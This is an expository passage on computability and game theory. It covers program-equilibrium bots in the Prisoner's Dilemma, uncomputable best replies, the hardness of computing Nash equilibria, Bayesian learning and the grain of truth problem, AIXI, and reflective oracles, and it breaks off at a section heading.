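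Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators. Against every other opponent it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent could run it once within the time limit, but one that ran it twice exceeded the limit and got 0 instead of 1. Quinn expected such opponents to defect anyway and thought he "might as well lower their score by 1".

Selbram's program copied its opponent's move in a simulation, but first checked whether the opponent handled its own source code properly. Selbram had expected many other simulators and much mutual cooperation. In the original tournament the program defected in every game.

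Defection did well because so many entries were simple. A reader examined the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a DefectBot. Another reader suggested that people who wrote elaborate programs had prepared for other elaborate programs and neglected the simple ones. Some entrants also ran short of programming time, and one removed most of an entry's features when it turned out to have bugs.

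The tournament was a poor test of program equilibrium, because the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent's code is to defect. The prize also depended on rank, so Quinn could benefit from lowering a rival's score without gaining any points, although lowering another player's score has no value in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

Several readers wanted a tournament with many generations, in which successful programs become more common. Duclaux and colleagues later calculated such a process for a population of eight programs, including bounded FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Every random starting mixture they tried ended in full cooperation. When they made the opposite assumption about two matches that depend on the bounded consistency problem, 95.9% of the mixtures still ended that way. But they took the result of each match from their theorems, so they did not count the time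 the players would need to search for proofs. Under Mennen's rules, a bounded FairBot with a blind search would have run out of time in every game.

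## Best replies and equilibria that players cannot compute

FairBot is uncomputable because of a rule about proofs, but players can also face uncomputable tasks in games that don't involve proofs. Economists knew well before 2014 that one such task can be finding a best reply, a strategy that earns as much as possible against what the opponent is doing.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. Suppose the players submit programs that read each other's text, and let M be any program for Row that halts on every text it receives. Column can then submit this program, B:

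1. Run M on B's own text.
2. Show tails if M shows heads, and heads if M shows tails.

B can obtain its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem, and B halts because M does. In the match, M receives B's text and shows the side that B has already worked out, so B shows the other side and wins.

B never reads its opponent's source code. It runs M no matter which program it is playing, so it shows the same side of the coin in every match. M therefore loses to B, even though B's move is fixed and M has B's complete source code.

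For example, suppose M runs its opponent for a million steps, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise shows heads. B starts by running M, which spends its million steps running B. B has not finished by then, so M shows heads. B, which needs slightly more than a million steps, then shows tails. Raising M's limit to a billion steps creates a new program, which a new B can beat in the same way.

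For any program Column uses, a similar program beats it by copying its move instead of reversing it. So every program that always halts loses to some other program, and none plays well against all the others. This limit applies to the players, but an analyst who has M and B can run them both and see who wins.

Randomising helps only partly. A program that tosses a fair coin in private breaks even on average against every opponent, including one that always shows tails, from which it could have won 1 every time. M might instead analyse its opponent first and toss a coin only if the analysis fails. B can then follow every possible sequence of M's tosses, work out how likely M is to show heads, and show tails if that probability is at least ½ and heads otherwise. M again wins nothing on average, even though B always makes the same move.

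### Binmore, Anderlini and Canning

B plays badly, since anyone who knew its fixed move could beat it. In the passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore argued that rational behaviour "should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He had in mind the bridge expert who usually loses, but says he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. By this standard no program that always halts is rational in matching pennies. The second part of Binmore's article, published in 1988, is largely about what it takes to model rational players as computing machines.

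Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, showed that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even with all the relevant information about the game. This also covers the case in which all the machines are themselves trying to optimise, so it does not depend on an opponent written only to defeat a particular machine. Anderlini interpreted the result as following from the fact that no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

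*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning 1992) looks for conditions under which an algorithm can act rationally. Canning found that it can if the games come from a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible for many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own algorithm, so no algorithm is rational for all of them. A programmer therefore has to assume something about the opponents before writing the player, much as the case for PrudentBot depends on the assumption that it will rarely meet a TrollBot.

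Whether a program can always play a best reply also depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot always does, because D is dominant. A less trivial case is two drivers on a narrow road, who each get 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a program that never halts keeps left by default. Row can submit the simulator, which runs Column's program and copies the result. If the run ends, Row keeps to the same side as Column. If it never ends, neither program halts and both drivers keep left, which is an equilibrium. Row's move is a best reply in both cases. This method fails in matching pennies, because no pair of default moves is an equilibrium there.

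### One opponent that no program can answer

B was written to beat M, but other programs beat B easily. A stronger result holds in repeated games, where a single opponent's strategy can have a best reply but no program can play it.

The players now repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and neither reads the other's code. A strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on the moves so far, and it is computable if a program can follow it.

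Economists had often represented players of limited ability as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Every automaton has a best reply that another automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find this reply. A Turing machine can always find it. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that making all the players Turing machines doesn't solve this problem, because in a large class of games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

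Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, say the key idea of this proof comes from "recursively inseparable sets", and they use the same idea for games in which each player wants the highest long-run average payoff. The following example applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Column treats Row's move in round n as the answer to a question about program n:

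- If program n halts with output 0 when given the number n, the right answer is C.
- If it halts with any other output, the right answer is D.
- If it never halts, Column accepts either answer.

In round t, Column runs each program numbered below t for t steps and checks any results against Row's earlier moves. Column cooperates until it finds a wrong answer, then defects forever.

Suppose that a program chooses Row's moves and that Column never finds a wrong answer. Column then cooperates in every round, so a second program can compute Row's move in round n by simulating the first n rounds. Let it output 0 if the move is D and 1 if it is C. This second program has some number e in the list of all programs. If Row plays D in round e, program e outputs 0, which makes C the right answer. If Row plays C, program e outputs 1, which makes D the right answer. Row's answer is therefore wrong, by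 the same argument as for B and M. Column finds this out after finitely many more rounds, which contradicts the assumption that Column never finds a wrong answer.

Every program that plays as Row therefore ends up facing permanent defection, and its long-run average is at most 1. Row's best reply is to play C in exactly the rounds where C is the right answer and D in all the others. No program can do this, but a player with a halting oracle could. Column would then never defect, and Row would get 2 or 3 in every round.

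Row must be able to answer a question wrongly by playing C as well as by playing D. If Column punished only wrongly played D's, Row could avoid any risk of punishment by cooperating in every round.

An ordinary computer could run Column's program for many rounds, because round t takes only about t² steps, but no computer could play Row's best reply. Dargaj and Simonsen credit Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang with showing earlier that a strategy computable in polynomial time can lack any computable reply that eventually comes close to the best.

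Nachbar and Zame's own theorem concerns discounted games, where later rounds count for less and the practical loss is much smaller. When each round counts 90% as much as the one before, all the rounds after the hundredth together carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. If Row knows Column's program, Row can work out what each possible sequence of 100 moves would earn and play the best one. This gets Row within 0.0001 per round of the best possible payoff. The search takes about 10³⁰ calculations, so it is computable but not feasible. In a discounted game, a program can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best possible payoff. With long-run averages, as in the example above, every program falls short by at least 1.

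These results limit the analyst as well as the player. An analyst can describe Row's best reply and prove that it is best, but has no general method for computing the move it prescribes in a given round.

Dargaj and Simonsen determined exactly which games have a computable strategy with no computable best reply when payoffs are averaged over the long run. Such a strategy exists exactly when a player can earn more than their minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the opponent's choice of action can hold them to if they then reply as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minmax payoff is 1 and a player can earn 3, so the condition holds. It fails in matching pennies, because a player who knows which side of the coin the opponent will show can always win 1, the highest payoff in the game.

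In *repeated* matching pennies, then, every computable strategy has a computable best reply, which is to run the opponent's program one round ahead and show the winning side. This doesn't conflict with the earlier argument about M and B, because the reply has to beat only one known opponent, which cannot read the reply's code.

Dargaj and Simonsen also asked when the computable strategy can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In any such equilibrium, the other player's strategy is by definition a best reply to the computable one, so no program can play it. Proving that such an equilibrium exists therefore does not show that two computers could reach it.

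### Players with too little memory to defect

The results so far assume that players have unlimited memory. Other models give them very little, which can change the theory's predictions. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, distinguish two such lines of work. Abraham Neyman began the first in 1985 by limiting what players can compute, and Ariel Rubinstein began the second in 1986 by giving players a reason to prefer simpler machines. Both used finite automata. An automaton plays the action attached to its current state, then stays there or moves to another state, depending on what the opponent just did.

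Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. If their memory is unlimited, both reason back from the last round and defect throughout, scoring 10 each in total. Now suppose each player must submit an automaton with at most nine states, and Column submits Grim, which has two. Grim cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The table shows what Row gets by cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on.

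| Row's first defection | Row's total | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| never | 20 | 1 |
| round 10 | 21 | 10 |
| round 9 | 20 | 9 |
| round 8 | 19 | 8 |

Only a defection that starts in round 10 earns more than 20, and it requires ten states. To treat round 10 differently from the rest, Row's automaton has to count the rounds by being in a new state in each one. If it were in the same state in rounds 4 and 7, for instance, it would keep repeating the same three states, because Column cooperates every time. It would then cooperate in round 10, as it did in round 7. With nine states Row therefore can't gain by replacing Grim, and two Grims are in equilibrium with 20 points each. If the rules allow a tenth state, Row gains by switching, and in the only equilibria without randomisation both players defect in every round.

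Only the players are limited here, since the analyst can check the example by hand. The limit makes both players better off, because neither can carry out the defection that would give the other a reason to defect earlier.

Neyman showed that players can come close to full cooperation even when their automata have far more states than the game has rounds, provided that the game is long and the number of states grows no faster than some power of its length. In his equilibrium, the players choose their automata at random, use their first moves to send each other coded messages, and begin cooperating only after each has repeated the other's message. Each automaton must be prepared for every message the opponent might send, which uses up the states it would need to count rounds. This construction seems unlikely to explain why real players cooperate.

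Penalising states has a different effect. Suppose the game has no last round and each state in a machine lowers its player's payoff by a very small amount. When two Grims meet, neither ever uses the state in which it defects. Row does better by removing that state and cooperating unconditionally, so the two Grims are no longer in equilibrium. Once Row has done this, Column gains by defecting. Cooperation needs machines that use their defecting states during play. One such machine defects in the first two rounds, then cooperates until its opponent defects, when it starts again. Two copies of it are in equilibrium if the players care enough about later rounds. In Rubinstein's approach, even a penalty close to zero therefore affects which machines can sustain cooperation.

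Restricting players to computable strategies can also reduce the number of equilibria. *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) studies repeated games in which one result is best for everybody. Such games usually have many equilibria, including bad ones. The paper assumes that players use computable strategies but may play other computable strategies by mistake. If the range of possible mistakes is large enough, only the best result can occur in equilibrium. Computability alone doesn't rule out the bad equilibria, which remain when nobody makes mistakes.

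### Finding an equilibrium

In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. His proof doesn't provide a practical way to find one.

One obstacle is that a program may be able to calculate the payoffs only approximately. Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, showed that if a program can calculate the payoffs to any desired accuracy, the game has an equilibrium in which everyone's strategy is computable. But no single algorithm finds an equilibrium for every such game.

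For example, a player might have to choose between 1 for certain and 1 + x, where x depends on some program M. If M halts after n steps, x is 2⁻ⁿ when the output is 0 and −2⁻ⁿ when it is anything else. If M never halts, x is 0. Running M for long enough gives x to any accuracy, but no program can choose the better option for every M, because it could then also be used to answer all of Column's questions in the repeated game, which is impossible. A player who doesn't mind losing a billionth can choose after running M for 30 steps.

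If the payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, a program can find an exact equilibrium of any two-player game. It guesses which actions each player uses, then solves linear equations for the probabilities. If the equations have no suitable solution, it tries another guess. With 50 actions per player there are about 2¹⁰⁰ possible guesses, so the equilibrium is computable but this method of finding it is not feasible.

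In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou studied whether a much faster method exists and proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that Papadimitriou defined in 1994. The standard example is a huge building whose rooms are connected by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one corridor leading in and at most one leading out, and a fast program lists the corridors of any given room. Starting from a room with a way out but no way in, the task is to find another room with exactly one corridor.

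Such a room must exist. Someone who follows the corridors from the start can never return to an earlier room, because its only entrance is already part of the route and the starting room has no entrance. The building is finite, so the walk must end. But if it has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, the walk may take longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

A problem is in PPAD if one can quickly translate it into a search of this kind. It is PPAD-complete if one can also quickly translate every problem in PPAD into it, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for them all. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that approximating a Nash equilibrium to a requested accuracy is PPAD-complete for games with three players. The problem is defined in terms of approximation because the exact probabilities may be irrational. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended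 the result to two players.

Equilibria can still be computed, and the theorem doesn't prove that finding them is slow. Most computer scientists believe that PPAD-complete problems have no fast general method, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, not every game is hard. The equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to find, and linear programming quickly solves two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta found that if the payoffs of a large two-player game are random, a quick search for equilibria in which each player uses only a few actions usually succeeds. But the games that matter to people don't have random payoffs, so this result doesn't show that they are easy.

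Rust's *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations* (1997) made a similar point before the PPAD result. Critics had argued that theories of rational behaviour and equilibrium are of little practical use because they require too many calculations. Rust replied that the complexity bounds these critics relied on do not prove that hard economic calculations are impossible, and he discussed hardware and software that could solve very hard ones.

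The theorem does count against the claim that players quickly reach an equilibrium in *every* game. If they did so through a process that a computer could imitate efficiently, imitating it would be a fast method for solving all PPAD problems. If no such method exists, there are games in which neither the players nor the analyst can find an equilibrium in a reasonable time. An analyst who predicts equilibrium play in such a game may be predicting something the players cannot do.

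Limiting the players' computing power can sometimes make the analyst's task easier. Earlier work by Christian Borgs and colleagues had suggested that finding approximate equilibria in repeated games is intractable. With three or more players, a major difficulty is finding the harshest punishment for a player who deviates, because the others must each randomise separately. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) assumes that the players are programs that run in polynomial time and that secure public-key encryption exists. The punishers can then coordinate their moves through encrypted messages that the punished player lacks the computing power to read. Coordinated punishments are easy to calculate, so an analyst can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. The result would fail if a player had unlimited computing power, because that player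 could break the encryption.

### When computation has a price

Most of these models treat a calculation as either impossible or free. Halpern and Pass instead deduct its cost from the player's payoff. In their first example, a player sees a large odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. In standard game theory, the player should give the right answer however long the number is, because calculation is free. If calculation has a cost, declining is better once the number is long enough for the calculation to cost more than $1.

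In their general model, each player chooses a Turing machine, which takes the player's private information as input and chooses an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine on each input. This number can represent running time, memory, program length, or a combination of these. A player's utility depends on everyone's actions and the complexity of everyone's machines, so a player may care about being faster than a rival. Equilibrium is defined as usual, with machines in place of strategies.

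Some games in this model have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. Without computation costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability ⅓. Now suppose a program that always plays the same action costs 1 and one that randomises costs 2.

Suppose Row's program randomises. Its average payoff before costs is a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each earn against Column's program, so at least one of the three does as well as the mixture. A program that always plays that action earns at least as much and costs 1 less. Row therefore gains by switching, so no equilibrium includes a player who randomises.

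If neither program randomises, at least one player doesn't win and has a payoff of 0 or −1. That player can switch to the action that beats the opponent's and get 1 at the same cost. So there is no equilibrium in this case either, which means the game has no equilibrium.

Here there is no equilibrium to find, as the analyst can show in a few lines, so the analyst has no equilibrium prediction to offer. How much this matters depends on how much randomising lowers a player's payoff. If it lowered the payoff by only 0.01 more than playing a fixed move did, two players who randomised equally could each gain no more than 0.01 by changing. Halpern and Pass note that a small penalty for switching programs would turn such a near-equilibrium into an exact one. They also prove that equilibria exist under certain natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no penalty.

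Halpern and Pass regard the failure of standard theorems as an advantage of their model, because it leads theorists to reconsider basic ideas. They also use the model to explain some observed behaviour. For example, people often cooperate in experiments where the Prisoner's Dilemma has a fixed number of rounds. If using memory reduces a player's payoff, keeping track of the rounds in order to defect in the last one may reduce it by more than the defection adds.

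Two bounded FairBots are also no longer in equilibrium if each proof search takes a small amount off its player's payoff. Row does better by submitting CooperateBot, which doesn't search. Column's FairBot proves that CooperateBot cooperates and plays C, so Row still gets 2 and avoids the deduction. Column would then gain by submitting DefectBot. Two Grims stop being in equilibrium for the same reason when each state reduces a player's payoff, because the player gives up payoff for a safeguard that it never needs against a cooperative opponent. Two CliqueBots remain in equilibrium as long as comparing texts reduces a player's payoff by less than 1. A player who skipped the comparison by submitting CooperateBot would face defection and lose more than it saved.

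Halpern and Pass reduce a player's payoff for running a machine but not for working out which machine is best. They assume that players already know which one is best and how much running each machine on each input would reduce their payoff. Rubinstein's automaton model makes the same assumption, and choosing the best machine can be harder than playing the game with unlimited memory. Halpern and Pass consider the assumption appropriate for players who understand how all the machines behave, through either experience or analysis. A player who meets an unfamiliar opponent has neither, and must first form a belief about what that opponent will do.

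## Players that must predict one another

A standard model of such beliefs is Bayesian. The player lists the strategies that its opponent might be using and gives each one a probability. After every round, it multiplies each strategy's probability by the probability that the strategy would have produced the opponent's actual move, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It then plays a best reply to this mixture of strategies, and the model assumes that it can always calculate one. Economists have asked whether two such players who don't know each other's strategies at first will learn to predict each other and reach a Nash equilibrium.

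### The grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that two rational players who repeat a game forever can learn to predict each other. Each player knows its own payoffs and gives later rounds less weight. If each player's beliefs also give some positive probability to the strategy the opponent is really using, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, both players eventually predict the rest of the game accurately and come at least very close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

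A player can learn to predict its opponent even if it initially gives the opponent's true strategy only a tiny probability. Suppose that strategy doesn't randomise and the player gives it a probability of 1/1,000 at the start. The product of the probabilities that the player gives to the opponent's actual moves can never fall below 1/1,000, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. Each time the player gives the actual move a probability of ½ or less, the product at least halves. This can happen at most nine times, since ten halvings would bring the product down to 1/1,024 or lower. If the player gives the true strategy a probability of zero at the start, there is no such limit, and the player may go on making bad predictions forever.

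The condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also playing a best reply to its own beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where it holds. The example uses a list of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The list also includes Grim, which never defects first. A patient player who expects its opponent to defect from round 50 on does best by defecting from round 49 on, which is also a strategy on the list. Best replies are therefore always on the list, and two players who give every strategy on it a positive probability have a grain of truth. Eventually, they either cooperate forever or defect forever.

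This arrangement fails once the list includes Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. After both players have defected, a patient player may want to cooperate once in case the opponent is playing Tit for Tat and will cooperate in return. No strategy on the list does this, so the list no longer contains the best reply.

The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium contains such best replies, but it is small and leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because no probability distribution can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies.

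### Nachbar's obstacle

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem extends beyond small examples to many infinitely repeated games. In these games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition called neutrality, each player will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not choose. Neutrality roughly means that beliefs that include a strategy also include its simple variants.

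Repeated matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Suppose Row can learn to predict every strategy in some class, and the class includes Row's own strategy, M, which doesn't randomise. If the class is diverse, it will also include a variant that works out M's next move and shows the side that beats it, as B did earlier. Row cannot learn to predict this variant, because Row would then beat it, but the variant wins every round. So the class must leave out either the variant or M.

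Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy all three of the following conditions:

- players can learn to predict the strategies they consider possible;
- their best replies are among those strategies;
- the strategies are diverse.

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replied that the first condition is stronger than necessary. To reach an equilibrium, players only have to learn to predict optimal play, which is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The two drivers on a narrow road play a coordination game. Neither gains by being hard to predict, so neither has a reason to behave like the variant in matching pennies.

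### AIXI and its copy

A more ambitious approach is to include everything a program could do. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised player that gives every computable environment a positive probability, favours those with shorter programs, and maximises its expected reward. An environment is whatever produces the player's observations and rewards, including any opponents. After a history h of actions and observations, AIXI follows the strategy π that maximises

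Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h), summed over all environments ν.

V(π, ν, h) is the expected total discounted reward from following π in environment ν after history h. The weight w(ν | h) is the current probability of ν. It is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)) times the probability that ν would have produced the observations in h, given the actions in h. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves an environment's initial weight. If the true environment is deterministic and has a 1,000-bit program, AIXI can give the actual observation a probability of ½ or less at most 1,000 times.

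This sum is not computable. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, therefore also includes programs that may get stuck and never produce the next observation. A program can list this larger set, but it can only approach the set's combined probability from below.

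AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable. An environment that contains a second AIXI is also uncomputable, so AIXI does not consider it. When two AIXIs play each other, neither assigns positive probability to the other's actual strategy, so they lack the "grain of truth" that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, regard AIXI as failing to capture an essential property of real agents, which is that they cannot be more powerful than the environment they are part of.

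Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help them predict each other. Each player can then predict any ordinary program, but its opponent also has the oracle and so isn't an ordinary program. Kusum notes that the same problem arises with every deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle makes it possible to compute the old predictor, but it also enlarges the class of environments, and the best predictor for that larger class can't be computed even with the stronger oracle.

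### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, closed this gap with an oracle that may randomise. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" M always stops with output 0 or 1, but it may toss coins and consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

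- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

A machine can ask an oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A deterministic oracle would be wrong either way. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make 1 − x equal to 1. The only consistent value is x = ½, because the machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly in that case.

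In matching pennies, each player can ask the oracle which side of the coin has the higher expected payoff. If Row were more likely to show heads, the oracle would tell Column to show tails. It would then tell Row to show tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out Row favouring tails, so both players must show each side half the time, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in every game with finitely many players and actions and rational-number payoffs, the oracle's answers to the players' questions are consistent exactly when the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

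In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the oracle's answers must lead both players to defect, because defection is dominant. Unlike FairBot, whose cooperation is conditional on its opponent's, these players use their predictions only to choose a best reply.

When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach. In the driving game, both drivers keep left under one reflective oracle and keep right under another. If the drivers consulted different oracles, they could crash even though each oracle was consistent. Sharing an oracle is therefore a kind of prior agreement, like the identical source code that two CliqueBots need in order to cooperate.

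Leike and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. They extended the definition to machines that may run forever. If a machine never produces an output, the oracle may answer as if the machine had output 0 or 1, so its answers don't reveal whether the machine stops.

### Convergence towards equilibrium

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They fixed one oracle and took the class of all strategies that probabilistic programs can carry out with access to it. This class contains all computable strategies and also best replies to beliefs about the class.

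The variant that was a problem in matching pennies no longer is. It asks the oracle which side Row is more likely to show, while Row asks the same about the variant. The oracle's answers are consistent only if each player shows both sides equally often, so Row can predict the variant correctly without beating it. Best replies that don't randomise still exist, but they are typically outside the class.

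Players who know the game and one another's strategies can all play best replies, which gives a Nash equilibrium. Bayesian players who know neither may never reach an equilibrium, even if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the actual game and the other players' actual strategies.

In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. One wins when the coins match and repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, and either could do better by changing. But each started out strongly believing that if it ever departed from its routine, it would probably earn nothing from then on. Since the routine earns something, neither player ever tests this belief.

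Thompson sampling avoids the problem by making the players explore. Each player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, plays the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the players do this in any computable game, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1. The players do not learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so their plans for those situations may be poor.

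The theorem doesn't predict cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that defecting forever is also an equilibrium, and that the players' initial beliefs and chance determine the outcome.

### Limit-computable players

The strategies in this theorem are limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a sequence of provisional answers that approaches the right one, even if nobody can tell how close the current answer is. FairBot's action is a simple example, because a program can answer D while it searches for a proof and change its answer to C if it finds one. The program eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell in general whether a D is final.

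In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One difficulty is that if two actions are equally good, which one a program estimates to be better may keep changing, so its choice never settles. Leike and Hutter also proved that a version of AIXI that accepts any strategy within ε of the best is limit-computable.

| Player | What a program can do |
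|---|---|
| Bounded FairBot | output the right action and stop |
| FairBot | output provisional actions that are eventually right |
| AIXI | neither |
| AIXI, to within ε | approach a suitable strategy |
| Thompson sampling with a suitable reflective oracle | approach the right probabilities |

Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program numbers all possible questions to the oracle. At stage k it writes a table of answers to the first k questions, with each answer probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and checks whether the results contradict the table. If they don't, it extends the table, and if no extension works, it changes earlier answers. The program revises each part of the table only finitely many times, but it cannot in general determine which revision is the last.

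### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

The 2016 paper also claimed that Bayesian players who know the game will approach equilibrium, citing Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, reports that neither the statement nor the proof of this result was quite correct, and supplies a proof. It constructs a single strategy, ζ, that belongs to the class and can represent an unknown opponent. For each strategy in the class, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ assigns any sequence of moves at least c times the probability that the strategy assigns it. The halving argument therefore limits a player's bad predictions against every non-random opponent in the class.

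If every player plays a best reply to ζ, the best replies are also in the class, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that such players come to behave as in a randomised equilibrium, since a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. They also corrected the 2016 paper's claim that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. All the players still need the same reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that the result is only as natural as this assumption.

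AIXI predicts its observations and treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also predict their own actions, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability s. Its expected payoff is 2s if it cooperates and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s if it defects. It therefore cooperates if s is greater than ¾, and two agents that know they are exact copies (s = 1) both cooperate.

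This is close to Rapoport's argument of 1966, and the same objection applies. One agent's choice has no causal effect on the other's, so a player that considers only the effects of its action will defect, as the players in *Reflective Oracles* do. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view and define new kinds of equilibrium for it. They also prove that the beliefs of an agent that gives simpler universes more weight will always link its own behaviour to that of its environment, because one program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two different ones. However, this positive link can be very weak, so the result alone does not show that s will exceed ¾ against an unfamiliar opponent.

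These agents approach an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues again meet by using reflective oracles. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to itself. Meulemans and colleagues call the agents "idealized" and suggest that they could serve as a standard for agents that learn together.

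Kusum studies prediction without action. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor for a class of environments can belong to that class, which no deterministic oracle allows. Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of what it observes. For example, every second bit in a sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule.

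The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that applies the rule to every second bit and copies the predictor's forecasts for the rest. This hypothesis is also in the class, so the predictor cannot do much worse than the hypothesis. The two differ only on the bits that the rule covers, so the predictor can give the right value a probability of ½ or less on only a limited number of them. That number is at most the length of the rule's description plus a constant. If the uncovered bits were one player's moves and the covered bits were Tit for Tat's replies, the predictor would learn to predict the replies without having to predict the first player's moves.

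### The distance from a feasible agent

None of these players is close to feasible. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", although they suggest that practical methods could follow from the limit-computable version. Their program for approximating the oracle searches through possible tables of answers. At stage 10 each answer can take 1,025 values, so the first ten questions alone have about 10³⁰ possible tables. The program doesn't have to try them all, but a player that considers all programs needs answers to far more than ten questions.

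Restricting the questions makes the oracle computable to any accuracy. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that if there are n questions, and the machines in them ask only those questions and at most B times each, a Nash equilibrium of a game with n(2B + 1) players and two actions per player gives consistent answers. For 10 questions and B = 3, the game has 70 players. But reflective oracles also yield Nash equilibria, so answering such questions is in general at least as hard as finding an equilibrium.

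Players that stop the approximation early may also not share the same oracle. The program can still revise its early answers, so two players that run it for different lengths of time may have different tables. In the driving game, one table could then give left and the other right. The convergence theorems don't cover such players, and a player cannot tell from its own table whether the other player's is the same.

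## How present AI systems differ from the players in the models

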